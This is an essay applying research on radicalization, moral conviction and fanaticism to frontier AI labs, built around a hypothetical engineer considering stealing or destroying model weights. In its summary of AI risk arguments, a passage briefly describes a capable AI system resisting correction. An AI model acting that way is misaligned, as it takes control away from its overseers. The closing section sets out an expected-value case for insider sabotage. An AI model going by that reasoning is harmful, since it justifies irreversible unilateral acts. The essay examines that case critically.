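# Radicalization through Abstract Moral Reasoning and Its Lessons for AI Labs

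## What radicalization is and how it differs from conviction and dissent

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept, and in rare cases commit, violence or other serious norm-breaking in the name of a cause. The concept comes from research on terrorism but is useful elsewhere. For example, an engineer at a company that trains advanced AI models might believe that the model now in training will cause a catastrophe, while her managers disagree. She might start to think about leaking its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) to outsiders, or about destroying them.

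She might be a radical, a person with a strong moral view, or a dissenter the company should listen to. People don't distinguish between these in ordinary conversation, and much of the early research didn't either.

### Opinion and action

Security officials took up the word "radicalization" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, hoping to identify attackers before they struck. A 2005 European Union definition refers to "people embracing opinions, views and ideas which could lead to acts of terrorism". In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) point out that this definition combines two outcomes: cognitive radicalization, which is coming to accept violence or other serious norm-breaking, and behavioural radicalization, which is committing it. Researchers disagree about whether belief or violence should be the criterion. Peter Neumann called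 this the "principal conceptual fault line" of the field, and *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum*, an article on male-supremacist extremism, describes it as still largely unresolved.

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) separates opinion from action using two pyramids. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who do not care about the cause. Above them are sympathizers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it, then justifiers, who do, and at the top a few people who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. At the base of the action pyramid are the inert, who do nothing for the cause. Above them are activists, who do legal things for it, then radicals, who do illegal things for it, and at the top terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. A person's place on one pyramid need not match their place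 on the other.

McCauley and Moskalenko cite polls in which over half of Muslims in the United States and Britain saw the war on terrorism as a war on Islam. They count this view as sympathy with the jihadist cause, which is generous, since a person can hold it and want nothing to do with jihad. At least five percent thought that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, or about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who had acted.

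Earlier models described radicalization as a fixed sequence of steps. In Fathali Moghaddam's 2005 staircase model, a person had to climb in order from a sense of injustice on the ground floor, through anger and the moral justification of terrorism, to joining a group and dehumanizing enemy civilians. McCauley and Moskalenko propose no fixed sequence, either within each of their two pyramids or between them. People skip levels going up and coming down. Almost everyone with radical opinions never acts on them, and some people act first and adopt the ideas later or never, for example because they followed a friend into a group or wanted revenge.

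The separation between radical opinion and radical action can be overstated. Wolfowicz and colleagues, who reviewed 127 studies, report strong correlations among radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and think that radical belief probably underlies almost all radical violence. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that many people join radical groups without holding radical beliefs. They also note that the two-pyramid model sorts people into types without explaining why anyone moves between them. Still, both they and the model's proponents accept that opinion alone is a poor guide to who will act.

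McCauley and Moskalenko describe a kind of lone attacker who does not fit their model well. These attackers are sane, socially connected and idealistic, and feel unusually strong sympathy for victims of injustice. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. By their account, he was moved to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of aborted fetuses. In such cases, radical opinion seems to lead directly to radical action through strong emotion. An engineer who can vividly picture the deaths of everyone she knows may have more in common with Waagner than with a recruit to an armed group.

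McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, cite survey evidence that readiness for activism and readiness for radical action are separate dimensions, so lawful protest is not a mild form of terrorism.

Nearly all of this research concerns political violence. Leaking, sabotage and fraud for a cause are also norm-breaking actions, meaning they violate a law, a promise or a widely shared moral rule. The distinction between accepting such an act and committing it applies easily to them, but the empirical findings are much less certain to apply.

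### Moral conviction

A moral conviction is an attitude that a person holds as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. The review *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) opens with Greta Thunberg, who began a solitary school strike outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 because she thought it was her moral responsibility to do what she could about climate change. By March 2019, an estimated 1.6 million students in 124 countries had walked out of school for the same cause.

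Psychologists identify moral convictions by asking people how far their feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs, typically on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". Two people can hold the same position on abortion, one as a moral conviction and the other as a personal preference. Skitka and colleagues also separate moral conviction from convention, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Americans think it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but fine in Britain, because the rule only coordinates traffic. People treat their moral convictions more like facts, which are true everywhere regardless of what anyone thinks. Across 21 issues in three studies, the strength of moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as universally valid. These correlations are substantial for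 attitude research, and they held after the researchers controlled for other aspects of attitude strength.

When a moral conviction is at stake, people tend to think that their duties follow more from the purposes behind rules and authorities than from the rules and authorities themselves. Skitka and colleagues stress that people can be independent of authority in this way without being hostile to it. But a reminder that company policy forbids copying the weights will do little to persuade an engineer who thinks that the policy exists to keep people safe and now endangers them.

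*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) argues that moral conviction can give people the courage to stand up against injustice even when they suffer for it, but can also feed dogmatism, vigilantism and violence. Conviction gives people a motive to act but doesn't determine how they act, and Greta Thunberg, for example, acted on hers by sitting outside the Swedish parliament.

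### Two accounts of fanaticism

Fanaticism is commitment to a cause that combines certainty, hostility to outsiders and readiness to use any means. That plain definition stays close to the one in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, where David Althaus and co-authors describe three features. The fanatic is absolutely certain, about facts and about morality. He divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". And he is willing to use any means, including brutal violence. (Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for something else, a readiness to let tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate a choice, and Althaus and his co-authors set that sense aside.)

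Each of the three features comes in degrees, and the dangerous form requires high levels of all of them. Their example of someone who falls short is a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs with less than full certainty and so might still change his mind. They developed the account to explain mass killing. By their count, which they admit involved debatable judgment calls, ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

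The philosopher Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, comes at the subject from a different direction. Locke, Hume and Kant had treated the fanatic as someone with a faulty relation to reason, who commits himself totally to an ideal, refuses to examine it, and claims some special warrant for it such as a revelation. Katsafanas objects that a peaceful Buddhist sage fits this description perfectly, and so, probably, does Pope Francis. Something has to explain the intolerance. His own account has four parts:

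- The fanatic holds a sacred value, meaning one that he refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods, and no argument can dislodge his commitment to it.
- He needs to treat the value as sacred in order to hold his identity together. Katsafanas calls this fragility of the self.
- He thinks that the value loses its standing when other people do not accept it, which is fragility of the value.
- He identifies with a group that shares the value, though the group may be far away or long dead.

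Katsafanas calls a value fragile when the person who holds it feels that it becomes less sacred if others reject it, as some opponents of same-sex marriage felt that such marriages cheapened their own. Someone who cares about the environment may instead want everybody else to care because one person cannot preserve a forest alone, which is a sensible worry about achieving the goal. Similarly, an AI researcher is not fragile just because she badly wants her colleagues to take seriously a danger she cannot avert by herself.

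Fanatics may also reason well. Katsafanas retells the case of Charles Freeman, a nineteenth-century Massachusetts farmer who killed his young daughter because he believed God required it. Afterwards he became sure that she would rise from the dead, first by the next morning and then, when she did not, on the third day. His thinking was otherwise orderly, but he would not question this belief. When the third day passed, he was untroubled and said that Scripture used the word "day" in its own sense and that he did not know its length.

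In a later paper, *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, Katsafanas (2024) calls commitment "devotion" when no argument can shift it but it lacks the fanatic's fragility. A devoted activist can make great sacrifices and still live with others' disagreement, while a fanatic takes mere disagreement as an attack.

Althaus and his co-authors include willingness to use violence in their definition of fanaticism, whereas Katsafanas thinks the four features dispose a person to violence that circumstances may prevent. Althaus treats immunity to argument as a defect, but Katsafanas thinks a good parent or a good abolitionist may share it. Althaus attributes the hostility to seeing the enemy as evil, and Katsafanas attributes it to an exaggerated sense of threat. A person who feels wounded by every objection to her cause but would never hurt anyone could be a fanatic by Katsafanas's account, though not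 the dangerous kind that Althaus describes.

### Brown, King, a whistleblower and the engineer

John Brown is the hard case in this literature. In 1856 he and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their houses, questioned them about it and killed them with swords. Three years later he attacked the government's weapons store at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start an uprising to free the slaves, and 18 people died. On McCauley and Moskalenko's model he stands at the top of both pyramids. He also held a correct moral conviction. By the philosopher Quassim Cassam's definition, a fanatic must have perverted ideals, so Brown is not one. Katsafanas replies that we still call people stubborn or cruel when they serve a good end, and that we should treat the word "fanatic" the same way. This seems right, because if the label depended on the merit of the cause, people would have to settle the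 moral dispute before they could decide whether someone was a fanatic.

Katsafanas thinks Brown probably was a fanatic, though his argument does not depend on it. He cites contemporaries who called Brown mad and monomaniacal, and Brown's view of himself as an instrument of Providence. This evidence shows that Brown was certain, but not that he felt slavery's defenders threatened his own identity, which Katsafanas's definition requires. Brown fits Althaus's three features more easily, at least if we assume he thought the slaveholders were irredeemable.

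Althaus and his co-authors contrast fanatics with Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time, stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. He had intense moral conviction but none of the three fanatical features to any marked degree. The pyramid of action handles his case less well. It places all illegal action for a cause on the level of "radicals", so King, who broke laws, ends up one step below the terrorists. Anyone who uses the model needs to split that level. King argued in his letter from Birmingham jail that a person who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and accept the penalty, which lets the public judge the act and the courts punish it.

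Now suppose the engineer takes her evidence to a regulator in a way that whistleblower law protects. She may have the same moral conviction and low opinion of her managers as before, and she may well anger the company. But she has broken no law, and she has handed the decision to someone who can check her claims and find her mistaken. She is an activist on the pyramid of action, and her dissent is not radicalization, even if it harms the lab.

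The engineer who is only considering whether to steal or destroy the weights has not yet acted. Her belief that the model is dangerous is not radical either, since it is a belief about a machine. She radicalizes in the cognitive sense when she comes to accept that stealing or destroying the weights would be justified, and in the behavioural sense if she does it. Her act would be unilateral, because she would be taking a consequential step without the agreement of others who could have objected. It would also differ from King's lawbreaking because copying or deleting the weights may be impossible to undo.

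Nothing said so far settles whether she is a fanatic. We would need to know whether a good safety test could change her mind, whether she thinks her managers are wrong or wicked, and whether there is anything she would refuse to do. She may well pass on every count. She may put the chance of catastrophe at thirty percent, as her managers do, feel no threat from their disagreement, and calmly calculate that she has to act anyway. She would then not count as a fanatic on either Althaus's account or Katsafanas's, and a search for fanatics would miss her.

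### "Fanatic" as a term of abuse

An old objection to this vocabulary is that "fanatic" and "extremist" are simply what people in good standing call people who are out of favour. The history supports it. Martin Luther, who did much to bring the word "fanatic" into use, applied it to the Anabaptists and other Protestant reformers, and urged reasonable people to "smite, slay and stab" them. Katsafanas, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, adds that Pierre Bayle used the label for Catholics and Hume for Quakers. In 1836 John C. Calhoun told the United States Senate that the abolitionists were waging a war of fanaticism. Twenty years earlier, William Wilberforce, who led the British campaign against the slave trade, had answered the same charge by saying that if it was fanatical to feel the sufferings of his fellow creatures, he was an incurable fanatic.

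Katsafanas replies that people also use words like "psychopath" and "egoist" loosely, and that psychologists and philosophers can still give them a precise meaning. His definition depends on how a person holds a value, regardless of which value it is, so it can apply to either side of a dispute. This is enough to save the concept, but it does less to protect the people to whom others apply the word. Fragility of the self is hard to see from outside, and a manager who finds an employee's warnings tiresome will be tempted to assume the employee has it.

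The practical problem is plainer with the word "extremist," which can refer to opinion or action. McCauley and Moskalenko criticize the US Department of Homeland Security for defining violent extremists as people who "support or commit" ideological violence, which they estimate multiplies the number of people counted as enemies by a hundred. They doubt that dropping such terms would help, because others would soon replace them, and they recommend specifying each time whether one means opinion or action. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that risk assessments that weight every warning sign equally can produce many false positives and stigmatize whole communities. An organization worried about its own staff would do better to name the acts it fears, such as moving model weights off a server, than to look for people with extreme views.

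### Two dangers at a frontier lab

This applies especially at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because views that sound extreme elsewhere are common there. Many people in and around these labs think that AI could cause human extinction. They reason roughly as follows. The labs are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers shape the goals of such a system through training instead of writing them line by line, and nobody has a reliable way to check the result. If a system more capable than its makers ended up with goals that conflict with human survival, it might resist correction, and its makers might not get a second attempt. Some people worry more about humans who would use such a system to build weapons or seize power. In May 2023 the heads of all three companies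 signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers reject the argument or think the probability is negligible, but an employee who accepts it holds a view that her own chief executive has publicly endorsed.

This creates two dangers. One is that an individual or a small group breaks a lab's rules for a cause. The engineer is an insider, someone with authorized access to the lab's systems, premises or secrets. She might want to stop the model, release it to the public, or protect it from its owners.

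The other danger is that a whole lab breaks society's rules for the sake of its mission. Its leaders might reason that somebody will build this technology, that their rivals are more careless, and that humanity needs their company to get there first. A safety law that delays them by six months, or a promise to publish test results, then starts to look like an obstacle to saving the world. Nobody has to feel like a rule-breaker, because the managers approve and the colleagues agree. Althaus and his co-authors prefer the word "fanaticism" to "extremism" for the related reason that "extremism" usually describes movements at the edge of society, and they also worry about fanatical ideas among people in power.

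Secrecy and loyalty tests may stop an employee from stealing from an AI lab, but they also make it harder for an honest employee to tell a regulator that the lab itself has gone wrong. An engineer who sees the lab break its promises to the public also has one more reason to break her own promises to the lab.

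## What separates people who act from people who only believe

Fewer than one in a hundred people who hold radical beliefs ever commit violence for them. Wolfowicz and colleagues take this figure from McCauley and Moskalenko, whose polls on suicide bombing are consistent with it. An explanation of radical violence therefore has to identify a difference between the few believers who act and the many who don't. The figure concerns terrorism, and the share of believers who leak or sabotage could be quite different.

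### Comparing believers with attackers

Wolfowicz and colleagues reviewed 127 studies, which contain 206 separate samples and about 350,000 participants, some of whom appear in more than one study. They drew 1,302 effect sizes from these studies, each measuring how strongly one factor, such as unemployment or anger, is associated with radicalization. They analysed three outcomes separately: supporting or justifying violence for a cause (radical attitudes), being willing to take part in it (radical intentions), and having taken part in it (radical behaviour).

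Each result is a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. If thrill-seeking had nothing to do with radical attitudes, half of the people who score above the median on thrill-seeking would also score above the median on radical attitudes. If both scores follow a bell curve, that share rises to about 53 percent with a correlation of 0.1, 60 percent with 0.3, and 67 percent with 0.5. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore too small to notice in daily life. Even with 0.5, guessing that someone above the median on thrill-seeking is also above the median on radical attitudes would be wrong about a third of the time.

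The table gives some of the pooled correlations. A dagger marks a result that chance could easily explain, and a dash means the review has no pooled figure.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More education | −0.07 | −0.03† | −0.04† |
| Being unemployed | 0.05 | 0.06† | 0.19 |
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Weak attachment to one's society | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
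| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20† |
| Friends who break rules or hold radical views | 0.17 | — | 0.30 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | — | 0.19 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | — | 0.35 |
| Excusing violence or other wrongdoing | 0.32 | 0.36 | — |
| Believing one's own group superior | 0.34 | 0.37 | — |
| Holding radical attitudes | — | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The strongest result for attitudes was that people who thought they had a duty to obey the law were much less likely to justify violence (−0.55). Depression and being an immigrant made almost no difference. For intentions, identity fusion, the feeling of being one with one's group, had the highest figure (0.52). For behaviour, earlier time in prison had the highest figure (0.63), followed by being male, recently losing a job (0.37) and having a criminal record. A religious upbringing and religious conversion were each at 0.01.

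Some of the high figures are less informative than they seem. Someone who tells a researcher that violence for the cause is justified will often also say she would use it, and a correlation of 0.48 between the two answers doesn't explain why people give either one.

Wolfowicz and colleagues pay special attention to three factors that correlate more strongly with behaviour than with attitudes: being male, being unemployed, and having deviant or radical friends. Correlations are usually weaker for behaviour, perhaps because acts are so much rarer, so these exceptions may help to explain why a believer starts to act. None of the three findings is solid. Unemployment has a correlation of 0.29 with violence in the European samples but only 0.06 in the American ones. The correlation for friends falls from 0.30 to 0.18 when one influential study is excluded. Being male has a correlation of 0.67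 in studies of Islamist violence but only 0.24 in studies of mixed ideologies, where the result could be due to chance. The figures for attitudes and for behaviour also come mostly from different people, so they don't show which believers went on to act.

Still, the evidence fairly consistently shows that people who commit radical violence closely resemble other violent offenders. They tend to be unemployed men with low self-control, a criminal record and friends who also break rules. This is useful for understanding terrorism, but much less so for identifying an engineer who is thinking about taking model weights. Few of her colleagues are likely to have a criminal record, so not having one doesn't distinguish her from them, and she would hardly have access to the weights if she were unemployed. Quiet theft by a trusted employee may also attract a different kind of person than a bombing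 does.

The evidence has other limits. In 186 of the 206 samples, researchers took all their measurements at one time, so they usually can't tell what came first. Unemployment may push a man towards violence, but a man who spends his days on the cause may also lose his job. Only about a tenth of the effect sizes concern behaviour. All the samples come from developed democracies, and 75 deal with Muslims or Islamist ideology, compared with 9 that deal with right-wing ideology alone. The search for studies ended in March 2020. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that a correlation does not show that changing the factor would change the outcome.

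Attacks are also so rare that even better studies won't make it possible to predict reliably who will commit one. Suppose that 5,000 people justify terrorism, 50 of them will act, and some warning sign shows up in half of the future attackers and a tenth of the others. That would be a very good predictor by the standards of this field, yet it would pick out 25 future attackers along with 495 people who would not commit an attack.

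People's statements about their own plans seem to predict action better than their background does. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite a comparison in which 64 percent of 125 lone attackers had expressed an intention to hurt others, against 12.7 percent of the general population. But 12.7 percent of the population is a very large number of people, so most people who express such an intention do not become lone attackers.

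### Need, narrative and network

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues propose a model of how the factors work together, which a list of correlations doesn't explain. The model has three parts, which are need, narrative and network.

The need is to matter and to be respected by people whose opinion one cares about. When failure, rejection or humiliation takes that away, a person looks for a way to get it back. The narrative is an ideology that gives him a way, usually fighting his group's enemies, and justifies violence against them. The network is a group of people who share the narrative and treat those who fight for it as heroes.

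Bélanger, Moyano and colleagues (2019), in *Radicalization Leading to Violence*, tested one path through the model, from need to narrative to network. They measured need as social alienation, or feeling detached from one's own society. They asked 470 Canadians how far they agreed with statements such as "I refuse to be part of Canadian society" and whether they supported political violence. More alienated people supported violence more, and those who supported violence were in turn more eager to join a group that would use any means to defend its ideology. The pattern held after controlling for other traits, such as readiness to sacrifice oneself for a cause, and the researchers found it again in Pakistan and Spain.

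These surveys can't show the order of events either. People who favour violence might come to feel alienated from a society that condemns them, or might pick up both attitudes from friends who are already in a radical group. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which they made Americans feel alienated and then measured their support for violence.

The experiment drew on Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, the ways people excuse harming others so that they can do it without guilt. One way is to dehumanize the victims by thinking of them as lesser beings. Another is moral justification, which presents the harm as serving a noble purpose. Bélanger and colleagues expected alienated people to do more of both. They report that alienation led to support for violence partly through moral justification.

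This is better evidence than a survey because the researchers controlled what came first. But it shows only that a passing feeling can change people's questionnaire answers, not whether alienated people go on to join a group or hurt anyone.

The same paper describes the Black Widows, Chechen women who became suicide bombers after Russian troops killed their husbands and relatives. Of the 26 bombers whose histories researchers examined, 24 had felt socially alienated soon after their loss. But many women who lose a husband in a war probably withdraw from society for a while. Without a comparison with Chechen widows who didn't become bombers, we can't tell whether alienation contributed to these women's decision to become bombers.

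Support for the three parts is uneven in the 2021 review. Excusing violence, which roughly corresponds to the narrative, correlates at 0.32 with attitudes and 0.36 with intentions. Friends, who roughly correspond to the network, correlate at 0.30 with behaviour, or 0.18 without the one influential study. The search for significance, where the model begins, correlates at only 0.14 with attitudes and 0.11 with intentions.

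Wolfowicz and colleagues defend the model. They think that a loss of significance works through other factors, for example when losing a job threatens a man's pride, so its direct correlation may understate its role. They may be right, and the figure for recent job loss is high. But nearly everyone suffers humiliation or failure at some point, and if almost any setback can count as a loss of significance, almost every attacker will have one in their past.

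### Twelve factors in competition

Factors that overlap can all look important when researchers study them one at a time. An angry person may also feel discriminated against and be deeply committed to a cause, so the correlation for each factor can partly reflect the others. Newer reviews tend to cover narrower questions, such as the role of the family, but *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured in the same people all twelve of the factors most strongly related to intentions in the 2021 review.

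The researchers surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries in early 2023. Respondents were supporters of the governing party in most countries, and Muslims in most Muslim-majority countries. To measure intentions, the researchers asked, for example, whether people would physically attack those who ridiculed or opposed their party. They then used several statistical methods to see which factors still mattered after accounting for the others.

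Three came out on top with every method:

- Moral neutralization, which is much the same thing as moral disengagement.
- Obsessive passion, a rigid attachment to a cause on which a person's self-worth depends.
- Perceived discrimination, the feeling that people treat one badly for belonging to one's group.

Identity fusion, which had the highest correlation in the 2021 review, was not on the list, perhaps largely because it overlaps with factors such as obsessive passion. None of the twelve factors covered a person's friends, so the study doesn't show how much a network matters. The result for moral neutralization is slightly less convincing because a scale of when people think it is all right to fight partly measures the same thing as a scale of whether they would attack somebody.

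The same researchers questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Moral neutralization and obsessive passion were again correlated with radical intentions, at least as strongly as in the general population. Perceived discrimination was only weakly correlated with them, and the true correlation may be zero. This sample is valuable because few studies of radical intentions include people with a history of political violence. But the researchers compared the prisoners with one another to see which still favoured violence, rather than comparing people who had acted with people who had only believed. Prisoners hoping for early release also had good reason to understate their support for violence.

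### Obsession and moral identity

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of passion for a cause, harmonious and obsessive, which outsiders easily confuse. Someone with harmonious passion may devote years to a cause, but she can set it aside for an evening, and her self-respect doesn't depend on it. Someone with obsessive passion finds it hard to stop and gives up friendships, other goals and scruples. In the 2021 review, obsessive passion correlated with radical intentions at 0.50 and harmonious passion at 0.16. The distinction resembles Katsafanas's contrast between the fanatic and the merely devoted person, and it gives some support to his view that a fragile self is part of the danger.

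*The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism* (Bélanger, Snook and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which messages in favour of peace made obsessively passionate people support violence more, apparently because they resented the pressure. The effect weakened when people first had a chance to affirm their own worth. A manager who lectures an obsessive employee about loyalty may well get a similar reaction.

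In six studies of their own, the researchers examined how obsessively passionate people see themselves. They showed participants pictures of paired characters, such as a hero and a villain, and asked how much they identified with each. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the obsessively passionate identified more with the villains, and people who identified with villains supported political violence more. Harmonious passion was associated with identifying with heroes.

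Bélanger and colleagues suggest that an obsessive person comes to see the villain as someone who does the harsh things the cause requires, and may see the hero as naive or as an obstacle to justice. On this interpretation, these people do not consider themselves evil. When the researchers put environmentalists into an obsessive frame of mind, the participants identified more with villains and endorsed violence more. Support for violence also rose when they had supporters of Black Lives Matter adopt the role of a villain.

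The experiment with roles is less convincing than it looks, because a person who has just agreed to play a villain may answer as a villain would. If the idea is right, though, a colleague who says "somebody has to do the dirty work" is more worrying than one who says "we are saving the world".

### Moral conviction as a motive

Far more people have moral convictions than are obsessed with a cause. Decety and colleagues describe two ways an ordinary issue becomes a moral one. It may arouse an emotion such as outrage or guilt, or a person may connect it with something she already believes is wrong. For example, an engineer may see the release date of an AI model as a business matter until she connects it with people's deaths.

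According to *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025), people with stronger moral convictions are more likely to vote, volunteer and join protests. They also tend to be more willing to accept deception, unfair procedures and even violence when these serve the outcome they think right.

The research on procedures is the most relevant to an organization. People will usually accept a decision they dislike if those in charge listened to them and treated them with respect. But this works poorly or not at all on people with a strong moral conviction about what the decision should be, because they care whether it is right. If a lab gives the engineer a courteous hearing and then releases the model anyway, the hearing probably won't satisfy her.

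Moral conviction also makes people less likely to go along with a group. In one experiment, researchers asked students whether they supported the torture of suspected terrorists, and how far their view was a moral conviction. At least a day later, each student joined an online discussion in which all the other members disagreed with them, and always gave an opinion last. Students with stronger moral conviction resisted the majority better, even when the researchers controlled for other measures of how strongly they held the view.

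To learn why convictions are so hard to change, Novak and Skitka asked participants in three studies (300 to 364 people each) whether their views expressed who they were as individuals or which groups they belonged to. Views that expressed a personal identity were more likely to be moral convictions, on six issues and in both the United States and India. Group identity made no separate difference. If giving up a conviction feels like giving up oneself, that would explain why arguments and majorities fail to change it. But the studies relied on people's own accounts of their reasons, and someone who has absorbed a conviction from her friends may sincerely experience it as her own.

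Decety and colleagues note that people hold moralized beliefs with high confidence and avoid information that could correct them, whether or not the beliefs are accurate. So the stubbornness that makes the engineer hard to bully may also make her hard to correct, and her managers will have trouble telling whether she is resisting pressure or resisting correction.

Moral conviction does not cause violence in most people. In *Social movements and collective behavior*, da Costa, Páez and colleagues (2023) combined 16 earlier reviews and found a moderate correlation of 0.29 between taking part in collective action and a measure that pools moral conviction with the feeling that something threatens one's morals. The correlation was somewhat higher for believing that the group can succeed (0.36). Some of the underlying studies counted attitudes and intentions as well as actual participation, so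 the link with participation alone may be weaker. They also estimate that only about two in ten instances of collective action are violent.

Whistleblowing fits the same pattern. Someone who reports her employer to a regulator has to resist her colleagues and put a principle above a rule, as people with strong convictions do in these experiments. Extending results from an online discussion to whistleblowing is an inference, but a reasonable one. Novak and Skitka mention Aaron Bushnell, who set himself on fire outside the Israeli embassy in Washington and said that he would "no longer be complicit in genocide". He took extreme action on his conviction without attacking anyone else.

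Stated support for violence also doesn't mean that a person will commit it. In the 40-country survey, ordinary supporters of ordinary parties averaged 2.13 for violent intentions on a scale from 1 to 7, yet very few of them will ever attack anyone.

### Sacred values and money

Organizations often offer discontented employees money to stay. If the dispute concerns a sacred value, the offer can backfire, with consequences worse than a refusal.

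Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and their colleagues tested this in field experiments with Israeli settlers and Palestinians, published in 2007. They asked people to react to imaginary peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding a large sum of money to the deal made those who did hold it sacred angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. A symbolic concession from the other side, with no cash value, reduced their opposition. They seem to have taken the money as an insult because they thought nobody should sell what it was meant to buy.

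People can also support violence because they think it is just, rather than because they expect it to work. Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor (2015), in *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, asked 209 Israeli students to write about either their own death or severe pain. The students then read about a missile attack on the town of Sderot, which in one version killed many people and in another only damaged buildings. After the deadly version, students who had written about their own death agreed more strongly that a strike on Gaza would do justice, but not that it would work. The overall effect was small, but it appeared where the researchers had predicted it.

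An earlier experiment, which Hirschberger and colleagues describe, is more encouraging. Reminders of death increased support for violence among Palestinian citizens of Israel who thought about the justice of their side, but reduced it among those who thought about the costs and benefits of escalation. Thinking about costs and benefits may reduce support for violence only when the costs seem greater, however. The engineer who multiplies a small chance of success by billions of lives is also thinking about costs and benefits, and she might reach the opposite conclusion.

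### Does ideology cause the act or excuse it?

This leaves open whether people act because of their beliefs or adopt the beliefs because they want to act. In France, the political scientists Gilles Kepel and Olivier Roy have quarrelled publicly over this question. Kepel blames jihadist attacks on the spread of a radical form of Islam. Roy thinks that young people who are already drawn to violent revolt adopt jihadism because it is the most dramatic cause available.

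In support of Roy's side, the content of the ideology seems to matter little. Most of the factors in the 2021 review work similarly for left-wing, right-wing and Islamist radicals, and the 40-country study found its three main factors in every kind of group it covered. Attackers often have criminal records, and a religious upbringing barely predicts who will attack. In the experiment on alienation, people who felt shut out of society became more willing to justify violence although nobody had taught them a new doctrine, so the feeling seems to have come before the reasons.

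Kepel's side can answer that radical attitudes predict radical behaviour at 0.30, about as well as having radical friends does. Ideology also determines the targets. An angry, reckless man with no beliefs about abortion may start a fight in a bar, but he won't threaten an abortion clinic. The same traits matter in every violent ideology, but that doesn't show that ideas are interchangeable, because an obsessive pacifist might have all those traits and a creed that forbids violence.

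The two sides are less opposed than they sound, because an excuse can also be a cause. Bandura argues that people use moral disengagement to get past their conscience before they act, as well as to feel better afterwards. It is therefore useful to ask whether someone would have acted without the belief. If a man already wants revenge but would not take it without believing that God approves, the belief is both an excuse for his desire and one of the causes of the killing.

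The most obvious way to test whether beliefs cause action or only excuse it is to measure people's beliefs before any of them act and then follow them for years. People should become more radical before they join a group or break a law if beliefs cause action, and afterwards if beliefs are excuses. Only 9 of the 206 samples in the 2021 review followed people over time, and the gaps between measurements were short.

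Another test is to change the beliefs and see whether behaviour changes. Programmes for former extremists could randomly assign participants to be offered either arguments against the ideology or a job and new friends. If the arguments alone reduced later violence, the beliefs must have contributed to it. Researchers could also look for cases in which an ideology forbids something its followers badly want. Followers who are moved by the doctrine will sometimes give that thing up, while those who only need an excuse will ignore the prohibition.

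The same tests apply to a single case. Suppose the engineer copies the model weights a month after her managers pass her over for promotion, and says she did it to prevent human extinction. Her explanation alone proves very little. It would help to know whether she was writing to friends about the danger a year earlier, whether she had turned down money or a better job because of it, and whether she had ever taken it seriously when that was inconvenient for her.

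## The argument from enormous stakes to breaking ordinary rules

Suppose the engineer is sincere, and her only aim is to prevent human extinction. She might justify destroying the model's weights like this:

1. Whether humanity survives matters more than anything else.
2. Destroying the weights would change the probability that it survives.
3. The right act is the one with the highest expected value, meaning the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.
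4. The cost of breaking the rule is small by comparison.
5. So I should break the rule and destroy the weights.

With about eight billion people alive today, if destroying the weights lowered the chance of extinction by even one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. A broken contract or a prison sentence seems trivial by comparison. Counting people who have not been born yet makes the figure far larger. The leaders of a lab can justify ignoring a safety law the same way, usually adding that someone worse would otherwise build the technology first.

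### Premise 1: the outcome matters most

Premise 1 is hard to reject as a claim about value, but a person can agree that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen and still think that some duties hold regardless. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with the visitor's organs, although five deaths are worse than one. That case involves only five patients, however, while extinction would kill eight billion people. Many philosophers who believe in firm duties accept that people may break them when enough lives are at stake, and nearly everyone would lie to save a city.

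It is easier to doubt that humanity's survival depends on this particular decision. The engineer has to believe that the model is dangerously capable, that its goals conflict with human survival, that the lab's tests will miss this, that her managers will release it anyway, and that nobody outside the lab will stop them. She also has to believe that she can destroy every copy, that the lab can't soon train another, that no rival will release something similar, that people will use the delay to make AI safer, and that the sabotage won't discredit everyone who shares her worries.

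If she is 90 percent sure of each of these ten things, and they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At least one is therefore probably false, even though she is confident of each.

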